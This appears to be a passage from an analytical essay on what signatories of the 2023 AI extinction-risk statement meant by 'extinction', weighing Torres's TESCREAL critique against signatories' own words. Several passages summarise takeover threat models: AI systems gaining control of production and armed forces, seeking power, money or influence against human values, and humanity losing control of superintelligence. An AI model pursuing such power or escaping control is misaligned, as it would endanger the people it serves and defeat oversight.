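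Musk wrote the post during a discussion about what to call AI. President Trump had signed an order in late September renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", and Musk had just announced that he preferred the new term (Pearl, *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). When another user remarked that Musk had been using it since 2014, he replied with the line about the bootloader. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (International Business Times UK, 2026) noted that he had recast an old warning as a possible success while keeping his concerns about safety.

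Others were more alarmed. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres collects several reactions, including one from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who concluded that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Teslo found the change striking because Musk had first become interested in AI as a way to fight Page's successionism. Musk's sentence does define humanity's success by what its machines achieve, but it leaves open whether humans would still be around to see it.

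Two months later Musk partly reversed himself. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), a Chinese news report of 3 December, he declined to reduce humans to a bootloader in the first episode of a podcast from the magazine Tablet. He argued that civilisation should keep humans as a backup, because they have shown that they can keep going on Earth, while digital superintelligence has not yet proved reliable. For the same reason he wants people to have more children and to settle beyond Earth.

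This is a direct reply to Torres's claim that humans would be useless, and it gives the builders of superintelligence a practical reason to keep us. That reason would disappear once the machines had proved reliable. It also values humans, as a backup, for the sake of what they back up. This fits Torres's remark in an interview published by ZNetwork that in this worldview "we matter for the sake of value", when value ought to matter for our sake.

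### What the definition changes in policy

People who mean different things by "extinction" can agree for a long time about what to do. Anyone who fears misaligned AI has a reason to slow AI development, whether they want to protect Homo sapiens or its posthuman successors. The two groups disagree about whether to stop that development permanently.

In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres traces this disagreement to 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed broad moratoria on research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he considered too dangerous. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could not accept a permanent ban, Torres writes, because without these technologies there would be no posthuman utopia. On this account, never developing them would itself be an existential catastrophe, which Torres defines as any scenario in which that utopia never arrives. Bostrom's definition is less specific.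 A permanent ban could count as what he calls permanent stagnation, but someone could accept his definition and still think our potential lies in something other than digital life.

Alexander has recently defended the same priority in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Torres quotes. He would give scientists the time and resources to solve the alignment problem and then go ahead with AI smarter than humans. Banning it forever, he writes, would consign us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

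Some invented numbers show how much turns on the definition. Let *m* be the chance that superintelligence is misaligned and kills everyone, and let *r* be the chance that Homo sapiens dies out anyway after an aligned one arrives. The chance that building superintelligence ends the species is then

P = m + (1 − m)r

If *m* is 10% and *r* is 50%, P is 55%. If Torres is right that humans would almost certainly not last beside posthumans, *r* might be 95%, which would raise P to 95.5%. Someone who cares only about having worthy successors can ignore *r* and will put the chance of catastrophe at 10% in both cases.

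The two also judge a permanent ban differently. If superintelligence is the only route to a posthuman future, a ban rules out that future. Someone who values only that future should prefer building superintelligence to never building it, even when *m* is 90%, although waiting until *m* has fallen would be better. Someone who wants only to preserve Homo sapiens should compare P with the chance that the species would die out under a ban, for instance from a pandemic that better technology could have stopped. This person has to take Alexander's "early grave" argument seriously, but not his "civilizational childhood" argument, because a species can survive without leaving its childhood.

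## What the signatories meant by extinction

The hopes of Moravec or Bostrom are relevant to the 2023 statement only if people who shared them signed, wrote or funded it. Torres claims that many notable signatories hold the TESCREAL worldview, and that this worldview was the main impetus behind the statement. The Center for AI Safety publishes the signatories' names, so anyone can check part of this claim.

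### The names on the list

In Salon, Torres quotes or cites nine people to illustrate the worldview. Altman, Ord and MacAskill are listed on the Center for AI Safety's signatory page. Musk, Bostrom, Moravec, Shiller, Page and Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey are not among the names shown there. However, the page shows only part of the list at once, and at least two people who say they signed are missing from that part, so a missing name does not prove that someone didn't sign. According to a Pixel Envy blog post from the time, *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Musk did not endorse the statement. In the LessWrong discussion *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a commenter asked why Bostrom was absent when Ord, his Oxford colleague, had signed.

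Moravec and Shiller, the two who openly favour the end of Homo sapiens, did not sign. None of the three who signed goes nearly that far in the words Torres quotes.

Torres has better examples than these. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of the Singularity, signed. So did Greaves, Yudkowsky, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism. If a TESCREAList is anyone who accepts more than one of the seven ideologies, many notable signatories do qualify.

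But that definition is very loose. An effective altruist who is also a longtermist meets it without being a transhumanist, and transhumanism is mainly what would make someone content to see the species replaced. Torres's claim about the signatories is therefore true under this definition, but the conclusion depends on a stricter one.

The list also includes many people with no obvious connection to any of this. Alan Robock is a climate scientist, Allison Macfarlane used to chair the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Laurence Tribe is a constitutional lawyer. Peter Prove directs the international affairs commission of the World Council of Churches. The environmental writer Bill McKibben published a book against re-engineering human beings, *Enough* (2003), so his concern about extinction was not the loss of a posthuman civilisation.

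We would need a count to know which group is larger. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan, two volunteers who helped write the statement and collect signatures, say that most signatories are academics who do not work for industry, but they give no figures. Being an academic also doesn't show which group a signatory belongs to, since Greaves, MacAskill and Ord were all at Oxford.

### What they said they feared

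Brauner and Chan also come closest to explaining what the drafters had in mind. They expect companies to replace expensive human labour with AI, and competition to push them into giving it more autonomy and testing it less. AI systems could end up controlling much of a society's production, management and armed forces. If those systems had goals that conflicted with humanity's, the result could be "human marginalization or even extinction". Brauner and Chan compare this with the way human intelligence let us control the fate of other species. The comparison suggests extinction in the ordinary sense of a species dying out, as the dodo did.

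Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, gave a similar account of "rogue" AI shortly before the statement came out. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* summarises it, money, political power or influence might help a system reach almost any final goal, and the system might pursue them in ways that conflict with human values. AIs that are good at spreading themselves would also become more numerous, so a kind of natural selection would favour selfish ones. The argument does not depend on what might replace us.

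Hinton has described several dangers. When he left Google, he worried about "bad actors" using AI for bad things. By the following year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), he was warning that AI could "control and obliterate us" within our lifetimes. Critch and Krueger also signed, and the aim of their survey of technical research was "the survival of the human species".

Other signatories had a wider range of harms in mind. Hendrycks sent CBS a list of "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks", which included the use of AI to make bioweapons, according to Bova (2023) in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, described dangers ranging from near-term effects on minorities to long-term catastrophe. Sohl-Dickstein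 (2023), in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, warned against treating such fears as competing scenarios, because he expects AI to have many profound effects at once.

Two days after the statement's release, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison that put AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear war, and had thought that asking for as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was a "really low bar." "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction,'" he wrote, adding that he should learn not to sign group statements.

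Schneier's post is awkward for Torres because it shows that a prominent person could sign the statement without meaning terminal, final or normative extinction. It is equally awkward for the Center, which wanted the signatures to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubted that the signatories agreed on which risks were existential and suggested asking each of them to rate a list of specific dangers by probability, which would have revealed much more about their views than their signatures did.

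Signatories have since become blunter. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and signed the 2023 statement, supported him publicly. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Hinton has estimated 10% to 20%, but Axios gives no time limit for his estimate.

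However, not every alarming remark is about extinction. Paul Christiano, another signatory, wrote that without better alignment we would permanently lose control of superintelligence and that "most people could die". If some people survived, that would not be extinction in any of Torres's three senses. Amodei's 25% is his estimate of the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes other than extinction.

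### Altman and Amodei

Torres's reading fits the heads of the AI companies better. In 2018 Altman joined the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains so that their contents could one day run on a computer. Torres quotes an MIT Technology Review report that Altman felt "pretty sure minds will be digitized in his lifetime". In a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", Altman predicted that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. He thought we could either serve as a bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it.

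Altman expects a posthuman future, and when he said we must be careful not to "destroy humanity", as Axios paraphrased him in 2024, he could have meant humanity in the broad sense. But he presented merging as a way to avoid being left behind by machines. He wanted people to be transformed and to take part in what came next, which makes his view closer to Thiel's than to Moravec's in that respect.

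Amodei is more guarded. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he looks forward to AI giving people control over their own biology, including their weight, appearance and reproduction. He thinks uploading a mind is almost certainly possible in principle but unlikely to come soon. Both hopes are recognisably transhumanist, but neither requires people to change against their will, and we can't infer from them whether he would mind if everyone eventually changed.

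### What origins and money can show

In Salon, Torres writes that at least 90% of the Center's funding "comes from the TESCREAL community itself". The figure is unsourced, and outsiders could not easily check it. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center's funding opaque, and *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that the Center did not immediately respond to a question about it. The percentage also depends on who belongs to the "community", which is disputed. The claim is plausible if it means that most of the money came from effective altruists, since Open Philanthropy was a major donor. But as Brennan points out, Open Philanthropy supports charities for both people alive today and future generations, so a grant from it does not show which kind of extinction the recipient cares about.

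Even if the figure is exactly right, it is better evidence about the Center than about the signatories. Donors can determine which organisations exist, what they study and whether they have the staff to contact hundreds of professors, but not what a professor has in mind when she signs. A doctor may sign a vaccination appeal funded by a drug company simply because she doesn't want children to fall ill.

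The history of the idea supports Torres's case more. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the argument about useful subgoals famous nine years before Bengio put forward his own version, and Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments even longer. Without Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the statement and the organisation that drafted it might not have existed. However, a person can accept the argument without sharing their hopes for the future. Someone who thinks uploading is nonsense can still believe that a machine with the wrong goals would seize power.

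The technology seems to have been Hinton's immediate reason for alarm. Brauner and Chan write that after five years of rapid progress, he came to expect AI to broadly surpass humans within five to 20 years. The TESCREAL worldview can therefore explain much of how the warning came about, but not why each person signed it.

### The dispute over the label

Brennan accepts that "TESCREAL" can help outsiders follow the argument over AI by naming what the opposing sides have in common. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths. Yet they share several assumptions that would surprise most people, including that human minds are not special and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats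 both believe in voting.

Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting all the others. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these movements. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes made a harsher criticism for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist organisation that Hughes helped to found. They called the idea of the bundle a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with different tenets and ignores the progressive wing of each.

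Calling Torres and Gebru's account a conspiracy theory goes too far, because the historical links they describe do not require a secret plan, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky do fit most of the labels. Brennan's objection is harder to answer. Evidence about the movements' founders does not show what ordinary members believe, and it shows even less about a climate scientist who signed a one-sentence statement.

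A better method is to look at what particular people have said. Torres (2025) does this with Musk and Thiel in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, and argues that many technology leaders see replacing humans with digital posthumans as progress. But neither man is among the displayed signatories, so their views are evidence about Silicon Valley but very little evidence about the statement.

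### Fearing more than one loss

Suppose every signatory were a committed TESCREAList. They could still have meant that they did not want everyone to die. If an AI killed the whole human population, the loss would have at least three parts: the deaths of the people now alive (*D*), the end of the species as something valuable in itself (*S*), and the absence of all the generations who would otherwise have lived (*F*). The total is

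L = D + S + F

Someone who sets *S* at zero, as Torres thinks TESCREALists do, still counts *D* and *F*. Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing still counts *D* and perhaps *S*. Both have reason to sign, so a signature is almost no evidence of how a person values the three parts. Brennan makes the related point about the whole dispute that a person who believes AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

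Transhumanists also have a personal stake in *D*. Torres writes that many of them hope to see the transition to digital life in their own lifetimes, because it might make them immortal. An AI that killed everyone next year would kill them before that could happen. They may be indifferent to Homo sapiens as a species, but it does not follow that they are indifferent to its living members, though the Salon headline conflates the two.

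Torres answers that the order of importance still matters, because a person who puts *F* far above *D* will sometimes choose differently from one who thinks mainly of the living. This is true, though the difference does not always favour the interests of living people as one might expect.

Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the chance of AI killing everyone from 10% to 9%. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average. If advanced AI would also cure diseases, and delaying it would lead to 100 million deaths, someone who counts only present people should oppose the delay. A longtermist, who also counts trillions of future people, should support it. These numbers are invented, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion made the same point, arguing that because a pause could lead to the deaths of many living people, supporting one requires either a high estimate of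 the danger or some concern for future generations.

In other cases, the longtermist ranking is much more threatening. Torres objects to Bostrom's argument that a tiny reduction in extinction risk could outweigh the certain deaths of many people. Brennan replies that philosophers in the movement mostly treat such conclusions as paradoxes to escape, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on them. This is some reassurance about how people in the movement behave now, but it would be more reassuring if they had a principle that explained where to stop following the argument, and Brennan admits that they find one hard to state.

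### The charge of distraction

Many other critics shared Meyer's complaint that the statement drew attention away from present harms. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at Gebru's institute, DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Baker listed present harms including biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and damage to the climate. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) thought that most signatories expected runaway AI to require another major scientific advance. If so, the three argued, more urgent risks deserve more weight. Schneier agreed with them, although he had signed the statement.

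Hendrycks replied that societies can deal with several risks at once. He told Popular Science that it would be reckless to focus only on present harms or to ignore them.

Brauner and Chan supported this reply by arguing that present and future harms have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. They describe an American healthcare algorithm that was supposed to allocate care by need but used past spending to measure it. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. The other cause is pressure to deploy AI quickly without enough checks or accountability. The Dutch tax authority relied on AI-generated risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty. Independent audits, public oversight of computing power and human control of critical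 decisions could help with both kinds of harm.

This works well for faulty algorithms and less well for the rest of Baker's list. A company can exploit the workers who label its data while its AI works exactly as designed. Brauner and Chan admit that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, and when they do, money and lawmakers' time have to go to one or the other. "Yes/and" is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't show how the time and money were divided.

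What the signatories meant by "extinction" affects how serious this charge is. If they fear that everyone alive will die, the Dutch families are among the people they want to protect, and the disagreement is about how likely and how near the danger is. If they mainly fear losing a posthuman civilisation, they are asking living people to wait for the sake of beings who may never exist.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

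In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed another statement, from the Future of Life Institute. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for doing so and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably.

Hinton and Bengio's support for the prohibition is hard to reconcile with AI successionism, whose adherents think it wrong to restrain our successors at all. It is easier to reconcile with the wider TESCREAL outlook, because the prohibition is conditional. Someone who wanted a posthuman future could sign in the hope that researchers would one day make superintelligence safe. But that person would have a reason to hesitate, because the condition about public support would let ordinary people refuse indefinitely, even after scientists had agreed that the technology was safe. Hinton and Bengio signed even though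 this could keep the posthuman future from ever arriving.
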